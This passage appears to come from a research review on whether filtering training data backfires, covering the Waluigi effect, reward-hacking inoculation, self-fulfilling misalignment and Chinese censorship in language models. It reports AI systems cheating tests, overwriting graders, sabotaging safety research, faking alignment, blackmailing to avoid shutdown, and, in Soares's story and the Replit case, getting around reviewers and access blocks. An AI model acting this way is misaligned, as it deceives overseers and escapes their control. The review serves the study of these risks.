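If a model needs to know a subject to refuse questions about it, then filtering out dangerous biology would make the model harder to control on that subject. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine. They fine-tuned chat versions of their largest models to refuse health questions and answer general ones, then asked the models new questions of both kinds.

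Only one of the three filters made refusal easier to teach. The model trained with token removal, which replaces each medical token with a placeholder, refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with almost no increase in refusals of general questions. Loss masking, which leaves medical tokens visible but doesn't train the model to predict them, led to slightly fewer refusals of health questions than no filtering. The document-filtered model refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

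Rathi and Radford attribute the good result to the task becoming easy, since the model only has to distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. Toxic text doesn't stand out in this way, because a hateful sentence may consist entirely of words the model has seen in harmless text. Removing toxic pages removes examples of people combining those words to hurt someone, but the words themselves remain in the training data.

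Another experiment supports this account. Simple probes on the filtered models could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, and the gap closed as the models grew. But the probes on the filtered models struggled to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease, since both subjects were unfamiliar to those models. So a developer who filters out several related subjects may not be able to teach the model to refuse one and discuss another.

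The difference between a style of speech and a body of knowledge therefore explains much of the disagreement, as O'Brien and colleagues suspected. However, the studies measured different things (detection, toxicity after steering, compliance after fine-tuning, and refusals), and nobody seems to have compared a toxicity filter and a knowledge filter on the same tests. A model can also refuse more reliably without understanding why a question is dangerous. If it refuses whatever is unfamiliar, it may also refuse harmless questions about other rare subjects, and a test with general questions would be unlikely to reveal this.

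### The Waluigi effect

The second argument for backfiring concerns character rather than data. Cleo Nardo named the "Waluigi effect" in a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The name comes from Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. The claim, as *thoughts on the waluigi effect* restates it, is that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it.

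Nardo argues that a chatbot works somewhat like an author, inferring from the text so far which character is speaking. Describing a polite, honest assistant takes a lot of information, but once that description exists, describing its opposite takes only one more instruction to reverse it. The model also learns from stories to expect a reversal. Fiction writers seldom state a strict rule unless somebody is going to break it, and a helpful character may turn out to have been evil all along.

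The argument also says that the switch is easier in one direction than in the other. Suppose the text so far leaves open whether the speaker is a sincere assistant $L$ or a villain $W$ who is pretending to be one. After a reply $x$, the odds become

$$\frac{P(W \mid x)}{P(L \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid W)}{P(x \mid L)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(L)}$$

A villain pretending to be a sincere assistant is about as likely to reply politely as a real one, so a polite reply barely changes the odds. But a sincere assistant is very unlikely to give a cruel reply, so a single one makes the villain far more probable. On this view, good behaviour can't rule out the villain, and a long enough conversation tends to end with it.

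This last step depends on the villain almost never giving itself away. If it does so in 5% of replies, 20 polite replies in a row multiply the odds of a villain by $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so each polite reply adds to the evidence that the model is sincere. The calculation also covers only a single conversation. It doesn't show that training a model to be polite makes the villain more likely to begin with, and fine-tuning may well make it less likely.

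*thoughts on the waluigi effect* raises another objection. If a property and its opposite are both simple and already common in the training data, then training for the property shouldn't make the opposite easier to get. For example, a model trained on web text can already produce rude replies without having to reverse a description of politeness.

The evidence in favour is mostly anecdotal. LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect* counts most jailbreaks as examples, including "DAN", a prompt that asks a chatbot to play a character free of its usual rules. It also mentions screenshots from February 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, wrote a story about a chatbot called Sydney that wanted to be free of its rules. But these cases include no comparison with an otherwise identical model without safety training, which might have complied with the same requests more readily. The conflict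 between training objectives that Wei and colleagues described can also explain why role-play jailbreaks work, without any reversed character.

No controlled test of whether training a model to be polite backfires seems to exist. Such a test would train two copies of a model, only one of them to be polite, and compare how much prompting each needs before it turns abusive. The limited evidence on safety training in general suggests that it doesn't backfire. The chatbots that Qi and colleagues tested seldom gave the most harmful kind of answer until they were fine-tuned. Safety training is easy to undo, but that doesn't mean it makes a model worse than it was before the training.

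### When permission to cheat keeps cheating from spreading

The third argument has the best experimental support, but it is easy to read too much into it. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Sometimes the model finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that the models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to accept the aims of their training. The most reliable remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the wider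 misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had discovered cheating cheated nearly every time. The researchers then measured misalignment in several simulated situations. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the law.

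On a combined misalignment score, where higher is worse, runs of the cheating models ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Models told that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" also cheated, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which this kind of instruction, called inoculation, had no measurable benefit.

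The models cheated because cheating earned the reward, not because it was prohibited, and they did so with or without permission. Permission can even make a model learn to cheat faster. It also changed how learning to cheat affected the model's other behaviour. A plausible explanation is that the model already associated cheating with bad character, so rewarding it for cheating also strengthened other things that a bad character would do. If the prompt says that cheating is allowed, cheating no longer implies a bad character.

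As a control, Jose and Stastny trained some models on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed. These models had neither permission nor opportunity to cheat, and they did not become broadly misaligned. The misalignment therefore came from rewarding behaviour the model had learned to treat as wrong, not from disapproval of cheating alone. A developer who can fix the tests does not need to permit cheating.

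Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view in debate. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models trained without such documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than any of the five runs of the ordinary cheating models, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 126. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment that they were supposed to break.

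### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Inoculation prompting doesn't remove what the model has learned, either. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws, which on its own can make a model hostile in ordinary conversation. During training, they put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples. After training, the models were almost never hostile without that instruction. But a prompt such as "You are evil" easily made them hostile, and "You write insecure code" also did to some degree.

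Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmless instructions resembling the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment, including some with the opposite meaning. The models had trained on examples of bad behaviour accompanied by that prompt, and the instructions that triggered misalignment had much the same form. The result looks a little like the Waluigi effect, since a description of good behaviour calls up bad behaviour, but the resemblance to the training prompt is a simpler explanation than a reversed character.

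Other ways of covering up bad examples had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code. Models still showed some effect when only 5% of the mixture was insecure code, or when they were trained on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure ones.

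Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its own models, which, unlike the models in these experiments, learn from answers they write themselves, usually with written reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues imitated either of these conditions, misalignment triggered by a cue became less common but did not disappear. Developers therefore have a reason to remove examples of misbehaviour from fine-tuning data when they can find them, instead of relying on prompts that permit the misbehaviour or on a large amount of good data to contain the effects.

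## Whether ideas about hostile AI arise anyway

A model may also pick up bad behaviour from descriptions of it. Pretraining corpora contain many texts about how AI systems can be expected to behave, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that such text may be making models worse. A chatbot continues a text in which an AI is speaking, so if most of the AIs in its training data are treacherous, it may write its own character as treacherous too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system is one that acts against its developers' intentions. One proposed remedy is to filter such text out of the training data.

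Critics answer that a capable system would think of deceiving people on its own. This is a special case of the argument that models can derive what a filter removed. Deception is in one way an easy case for that argument, because a filter that removes every story about a treacherous robot still leaves the swindlers and spies of ordinary fiction. But a model that works out the idea of deception defeats the filter only if it then deceives somebody. This differs from filtering out a laboratory method, where the filter has failed as soon as the model works out the method.

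### The nearest plan that still works

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a general reason to expect unwanted behaviour to return. A penalty rules out a plan the programmers have seen but doesn't change the goal that made the plan attractive. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. As they penalise each new plan, the AI moves on to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on any list, then to paying humans to administer the heroin.

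In symbols, let $\Pi_i$ be the plans the AI can think of at stage $i$, and $U_i$ its score for each of them. It chooses

$$X_i = \arg\max_{x \in \Pi_i} U_i(x)$$

and the programmers, who dislike $X_i$, replace the score with $U_{i+1} = U_i - P_i$, where $P_i$ is a penalty on plans they consider similar. All is well until the AI can think of more plans. The best plan in the larger set $\Pi_{i+1}$ is then likely to be a close relative of $X_i$, changed just enough to escape the penalty.

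Yudkowsky expects this only when the AI searches for whatever achieves its goal, there are too many possible plans for anyone to list, and the programmers can't state exactly what they want. Tic-tac-toe has so few moves that a programmer can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other move amounts to playing there. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that any design with this problem is probably unworkable for many other reasons, and that advanced AI may not pursue explicitly written goals at all. Chatbots fit Yudkowsky's conditions rather poorly. Models trained by reinforcement learning to complete long tasks fit them better, because the training rewards whatever works.

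AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes a case at Replit, a company that makes programming tools. Its AI agent had been told to leave a critical file alone, but editing it was the obvious way to solve a problem, and the agent did so. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block and then tried to persuade users to make the change for it. The agent's behavior can be explained by the usefulness of the edit alone, without any influence from science fiction. But the agent's model was presumably trained on plenty of science fiction, so the case can't show that a model trained without it would have behaved the same way.

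### Soares's story of the laboratory

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied similar reasoning to deception in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He argues that if deceiving its operators would help an AI achieve its aims, that is a fact about the world, and it remains true even if developers train the AI to avoid every deceptive thought they recognise. A system that is generally good at exploiting useful facts may therefore come to exploit this one.

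Soares makes the argument through a story about an AI that designs biological experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Training has given it an internal detector that shuts down any line of thought leading towards deception.

The AI has assembled an unusually long batch of instructions and checks what might go wrong. It simplifies the plan and looks for flaws in the simple version, a method that has worked well recently. Longer batches have led to disproportionately longer delays in the past, so the AI extrapolates and finds a more than 1% chance that the laboratory will be locked up for 200 years. In reality, people are reading the long batches and often throwing them out. The AI doesn't remember these rejections because its developers left them out of its training to keep it from learning to resist interruption.

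The AI can't ask how to avoid human review because the detector blocks that question, but it can investigate a delay. It finds that unfamiliar instructions take longer than familiar ones, and that the delays vary with the style of the operators' questions that day. Its next thoughts come too close to deception, and the investigation stalls.

Another process in the AI, which keeps work moving, treats the stall as a fault. It tries a standard method for hard problems, translating this one into an abstract network of points and weighted links and searching for a solution there. The operators become points, and their tendency to check things carefully becomes a weight. The detector has never had to handle such networks, and making it do so might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic, which rely on the same format. The search soon finds a solution, which is to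 wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen small requests before the long one.

The AI has now found a way past its reviewers without any thought that the detector would flag as deceptive. When it translates the solution back into ordinary terms, it sees that it had all the necessary information from the start. It concludes that something is interfering with its thinking on certain topics, and starts fixing that too.

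Soares calls the story unlikely and far too specific. But he claims that skills powerful enough for difficult research can be combined in many ways, and that if this combination doesn't get round the detector, another will. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the AI would resort to abstract networks instead of something more mundane, which Soares thought was a fair question. The story also depends on the AI's problem-solving generalising much better than its idea of what counts as deception. An AI that understood its own plan might recognise the schedule as a trick. Soares replies to a related objection that an AI can understand its own reasoning perfectly well and still not care about reporting it honestly.

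### Knowing about deception and being inclined to it

That answer shifts the dispute from what a model knows to what it is disposed to do, and Turner's case for exclusion also rests on disposition. Turner accepts that a filtered model may eventually find out about deception, but worries that training on text in which AIs deceive people strengthens whatever in the model produces such behaviour. Turner compares this to training a model on more mathematics than code, which makes it more mathematically minded even though it still knows that code exists. Turner suspects that a model that later works out what the filter removed would not necessarily start to behave as the missing books predicted, but wants somebody to test this.

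Raemon, a LessWrong user, objected in the comments that the bias itself would come back. Raemon granted that text about hostile AI might matter for the first few generations of slightly superhuman systems, but expected those systems to rediscover the same tendencies after repeatedly redesigning themselves, "as [they] gained superhuman levels of competence". Turner replied that this missed the point because awareness of deception was never the issue. Raemon answered that the two probably agreed about what would happen to models in the near term, and that deception by systems less intelligent than people didn't matter very much.

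Turner's distinction is a good reply to the view that a model will deceive people as soon as it learns that it can, since most adults know how fraud works and don't commit it. The distinction is less effective against Raemon and Soares, who expect deception to return because it is useful. Its usefulness depends on the system's aims, and Soares agrees that the problem would disappear for an AI whose aims deception did not serve. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether early training text has a lasting influence on a model's aims, or whether training on difficult tasks replaces them with aims that deception serves.

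Filtering might be worthwhile even if it only delayed discovery. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports an argument by Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for removing descriptions of the security measures that developers use on their own models. A model that has to work out for itself how to defeat those measures is more likely to make a mistake and get caught. The concern here is hazardous knowledge, as with virology, and the argument doesn't depend on any assumption about the model's character. However, Raemon wants to use slightly superhuman systems to help make much more powerful ones safe, and a system that lacks information about how AI can go wrong would be a poor assistant.

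### Documents about a cheating Claude

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (a different group from the one that studied relearning) tested whether descriptions of reward hacking alone can change a model's behaviour. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one about an imaginary world where Claude cheats on its tasks whenever it can and one about a world where it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking at length without giving an example. The researchers then trained several pretrained models on the documents for three passes. The cheating set had about 150 million tokens and the honest set about 92 million.

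They then set tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications, where a model could cheat by exaggerating. In the largest model, cheating rose from 4.7% of answers to 9.1% after the documents about a cheating Claude, or fell to 3.5% after the other documents. In a version of Claude Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%. There were exceptions, including one fairly large model in which the documents about a cheating Claude did not increase cheating. The researchers could not explain why.

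The models' written reasoning changed more clearly. The largest model reasoned about how to maximise its reward in 0.5% of cases before training on the documents and in 7.3% afterwards. Larger models showed bigger increases. Serious cheating remained rare. After light further training that rewarded only the format of answers, Haiku tried to overwrite the program that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model not trained on the documents.

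More realistic training removed most of this. Hu and colleagues tried fine-tuning the model on conversations, and also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Both methods brought attempts to overwrite the grader back to roughly zero. With one form of reinforcement learning, deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Milder effects, such as flattering users about their politics, sometimes remained in weaker form. Developers normally use both kinds of training in sequence, which would probably remove more.

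A smaller experiment supports both sides of the argument. The researchers took models that had been fine-tuned to be helpful and now showed almost no interest in reward, and trained them by reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat more, whichever documents they had been trained on earlier, as those who expect the behaviour to emerge anyway would predict. But the models trained on documents about Claude cheating reasoned about reward much more often than the rest, so the fine-tuning had hidden the documents' effect without removing it.

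Hu and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. Their models were trained on a very large amount of text about one subject just before testing, whereas stories about hostile AI are sparse in an ordinary training corpus.

### Pretraining with and without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to ordinary conditions by pretraining models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers filtered one model's corpus to remove text about AI and text that mentioned other intelligent non-human characters negatively. The filter flagged about 9% of the main corpus. Two other models trained on the full corpus plus an extra 1% of synthetic documents, in which AIs facing a high-stakes decision behaved either badly or well.

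To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with one acceptable action and one misaligned one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions, which came from articles, but not those in the rest, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

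| Pretraining corpus | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI led models to make better choices on this test, so the unwanted tendency did not fully return. But the filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals, so the experiment can't show which removal mattered.

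Each question has only two answers, so a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned one half the time. The unfiltered model chose it 45% of the time, so on average its answers were closer to random than to consistently hostile. Billions of extra tokens about misbehaving AI raised that figure by only six points on the questions they were written for and not at all on the others. This is fairly weak evidence that stories of hostile AI produce hostile models. The evidence that stories of well-behaved AI help is much stronger, because the improvement carried over to situations that no document had covered.

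Adding good examples also worked better than removing text, which recalls Maini and colleagues' success with rewritten harmful pages. Tice and colleagues point out that the AIs in their documents often consider the harmful option and reject it, while the filtered model's training data contained hardly any examples of an AI in that position. The improvement came with a drop of two to four percentage points in average scores on seven tests of general ability. In the model trained on the good examples throughout pretraining, accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%.

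Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same chatbot training, with about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions and the one with good examples on 9%. The gap between the two had been 36 points before this training and was 25 points after it, so roughly

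$$\frac{34 - 9}{45 - 9} \approx 69\%$$

of the advantage survived, though the change of prompt makes the comparison inexact. The model that had read about misaligned AI ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one, which is the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may have made it easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found with toxic text.

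The good examples worked nearly as well when they were added late. A model trained on them only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after chatbot training, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many from the start. A developer could therefore train an existing model on them.

### How much later training overrides

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about an AI that turns against its developers, has an interest in whether such stories do harm. It argues that pretraining text influences a model's values much less than later training does. Claude's pretraining text included stories about the Terminator, but it mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be. The group expects reinforcement learning on difficult problems to become more important as text runs out, and to teach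 models to pursue success and power whatever their pretraining text contains. It cites Hu and colleagues' finding that ordinary training removed most of the effect. If the group is wrong, it would want AI companies to clean their training data, which makes more sense than asking everyone to stop writing about the danger.

A reader objected that a sufficiently capable model might pretend to accept later training to protect the aims it acquired in pretraining. Scott Alexander of the AI Futures Project replied that a model could do this only if it could already pursue goals by the end of pretraining. The group thinks models mostly learn to pursue goals later, from the same reinforcement learning that replaces their earlier aims, but Alexander conceded there could be complications.

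Anthropic has since published evidence that pretraining still matters where later training has gaps. In tests with invented scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that the models had learned to behave well mainly in conversation, and that when they had to act through software tools, they fell back on what their pretraining text had led them to expect of an AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

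The researchers then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories of AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In other experiments, improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiment doesn't establish this, because the added training could reduce blackmail even if hostile stories hadn't caused it. To test the company's explanation, researchers would have to remove those stories from the training data and see whether the blackmail stopped.

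Anthropic's report on Claude 4, quoted in Transformer, gives more direct evidence. During training, the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from an earlier Anthropic study, probably because it had been trained on the study's published transcripts. Those transcripts were about Claude, so they may have influenced the model more than a film about a hostile AI would.

Better training after pretraining can also close the gaps. Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in their tests, but this lowered its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. This fits the AI Futures Project's view that later training can outweigh what a model learned in pretraining, if the later training covers the right situations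 or teaches principles that carry over to them.

None of these experiments tests Soares's argument or Raemon's prediction, which concern systems that solve problems beyond human ability and, in Raemon's case, redesign themselves. Tice and colleagues' models only chose between two written options, and they had no reinforcement learning on long tasks, which is where Soares would expect deception to arise. Researchers could run a closer test with existing methods by taking a model pretrained without text about AI and an otherwise identical unfiltered model, training both on tasks that reward misleading a supervisor, and comparing how soon each begins to do it. If both took equally long to start, filtering would have made no difference to how well the model resisted learning to deceive. If the filtered model started much later, or stopped more readily once deception was no longer rewarded, the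 text would have mattered even though both models learned to deceive.

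## Political censorship in language models

For decades the Chinese government has removed accounts of protests and dissidents from the country's internet, and since 2023 it has required AI companies to restrict what their models write. China is therefore a large-scale, though unplanned, test of whether a suppressed view of the world comes back, but several kinds of suppression act at once. When a chatbot avoids the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, its training data may have left out the event, it may have been trained to avoid the subject, or another program may have deleted its answer.

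### The layers of Chinese censorship

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the rules AI companies have to follow. Generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion or harm the nation's image. Before releasing a model to the public, a company has to pass a security assessment, ensure its training data is lawful, and prevent forbidden content by screening it and retraining the model.

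Suppression starts with the training text. After decades of censorship, Chinese websites contain little about collective protest, and developers may exclude more sources. During a government campaign in 2025, the company BaiChuan stopped using data sources that the regulator considered questionable. Fine-tuning can then teach a model to decline political questions or answer them in the government's terms. If the wrapper account of fine-tuning applies here, the model keeps whatever it learned before. Finally, the company can block questions and answers on its own website. People who download an open-weight model avoid these blocks, but not the effects of data selection and fine-tuning.

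Reframing is harder to notice than refusal. When asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model left out the system that blocks foreign websites and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu count such fabrications as a sign of censorship, but acknowledge that a model may also produce them because its training data contained too little on the subject.

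### Refusals by model and by language

Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the GPT models.

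The Chinese models refused less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which suggests that gaps in Chinese source text did not cause most of the refusals. The Chinese models also refused much less on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't be the main explanation. Deliberate restriction by the companies is the most likely one, though Pan and Xu caution that an observational study can't establish the cause. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was based on a version released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with deliberate restriction, but the model's academic origins may also explain its fewer refusals.

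Pan and Xu sent their questions through programming interfaces and saw only the responses, so they couldn't tell a refusal by the model from a block by the company. Separating the two requires inspecting the traffic between a chatbot's website and the user's browser.

### Answers written and then withdrawn

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, intercepted that traffic on their own computers. In March 2025 they asked five Chinese services 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese (standard in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong). They asked each question five times. The table shows the share of questions that each service blocked at least once.

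| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

These figures leave out refusals by the model itself, so Doubao's low rate doesn't mean it answers freely. The language of the question mattered less than who built the product, as in Pan and Xu's comparison. Ablove and colleagues used the services from the United States, so the filters also applied abroad.

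The services can block a question when it arrives, after a web search, or once the model has begun to answer. In the last case, the browser had often received most of the answer before the service withdrew it. Withdrawn answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model wrote a short, accurate reply naming Xi Jinping, and the website then replaced it with a content warning.

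A model that writes a forbidden answer has evidently not learned to refuse that question. The researchers left web search on, so an answer could have come from a web page even if the model lacked the knowledge. However, DeepSeek's model did not search for most of the questions that passed the first filter. The service withdrew about 12% of the answers written without a search, and the model must have drawn those answers from its weights.

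Filters on answers were inconsistent. The services withdrew their answers to 349 questions at least once, but did so all five times for only 29 of them. Filters on incoming questions were much more consistent, and four of the five services blocked the same questions every time.

### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which gives researchers another place to look for suppressed material. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, collected 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of articles censored in China, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each. They then calculated

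$$\text{relevance} = \frac{\text{topic words in the answer}}{\text{topic words in the reasoning}} \times 100$$

where the topic words are those that name the topic in the prompt. Twelve topics (1.9%) produced an error message or nothing at all. For another 72 (11.1%), the relevance was zero, so the topic appeared in the reasoning and vanished from the answer. Neither happened with any of 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 wildfires on Maui. The answers that dropped the topic mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

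The 1.9% is far lower than the 36% that Pan and Xu measured for DeepSeek, but the two studies define refusal differently. If R1 reasoned about a topic and then only apologised, Pan and Xu would call that a refusal, whereas Qiu and colleagues would presumably count it among the 72. The prompts also differed. Qiu and colleagues asked for comments on social issues, while many of Pan and Xu's questions were about dissidents and protests.

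The 11.1% is also weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems. The prompt contains the topic words, so R1 could repeat them in its reasoning just to note that the subject was sensitive. The figure therefore measures how often the answer dropped the topic, not how often R1 recalled a censored fact and withheld it.

To find out what R1's answers left out, Qiu and colleagues gave its reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. Compared with that output, R1's answers mentioned the government, the law and transparency less often and innovation more often. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, also uses the word "innovation" often. However, the words most often missing from R1's answers included "objective", "suggestion" and "improve". V3 might well use those words if it responded to the reasoning as if marking an essay,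 so some of the difference may not be due to censorship.

R1's reasoning isn't a full record of the information the model has learned. About a quarter of the historical topics triggered censorship, but R1 and V3 still gave similar answers on those topics. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning had already strayed from the question.

### A student without its teacher's censorship

Companies outside China increasingly train models on the outputs of Chinese ones, which could spread the censorship. In July 2026, the news site Semafor reported on a test of this by CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customised models for business. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and, according to its *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS as the student.

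CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and one about a comparable subject elsewhere. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The pairing helps to separate reluctance to discuss China from reluctance to discuss grim subjects in general. AI models from four American companies scored the answers from 0 to 100. The teacher's answers on sensitive subjects were seven standard deviations from what CTGT expected, while the student behaved like the original GPT-OSS. The teacher, DeepSeek's model, claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, while the student described the evidence.

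CTGT trained GPT-OSS, an American model that could already discuss the camps, on outputs from DeepSeek's model and found that it could still discuss them afterward. Semafor's reporter concluded that censorship may be easy to strip away, but CTGT didn't remove any censorship from DeepSeek's model. The experiment also doesn't show a suppressed view returning, because nobody had suppressed it in GPT-OSS.

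The result also fits the research on subliminal learning, since this teacher and student had different base models. CTGT intended the student for financial reasoning, so the training data may have contained little about Chinese politics. The experiment covers only one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to carry over. CTGT has an interest in showing that distillation is safe because it sells distilled models, although it says those don't use Chinese models.

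Results look quite different when the student model is Chinese. *R1dacted* (2025) examined R1's censorship and whether it carries over to models distilled from R1. According to Qiu and colleagues, it found much more censorship in versions of Alibaba's Qwen distilled from R1 than they themselves found in R1. Alibaba is subject to the same rules as R1's developer, so the distilled models may have inherited the censorship from Qwen rather than from R1. Distilling one teacher into both a Chinese and an American model, with the same training data, would help settle this.

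### State media in Western training data

American developers don't have to follow Chinese rules, but they collect text from an internet those rules have shaped. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for passages from state-coordinated media. The passages came from newspaper articles that followed a government script and from articles in an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

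To measure the effect of scripted articles in state-controlled news, the researchers gave Llama 2, a mostly English model with 13 billion weights, additional pretraining in Chinese. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was not an autocracy, while a copy trained on the same number of ordinary web documents still answered that it was.

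Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on commercial models, so Waight and colleagues asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question about half the time. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, answers in that language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free.

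Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated several of the tests on models from 2026 and found the same pattern. The newer models also completed distinctive phrases from state media much more often. Of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. One would expect this if deliberate training had added to the influence of the source text.

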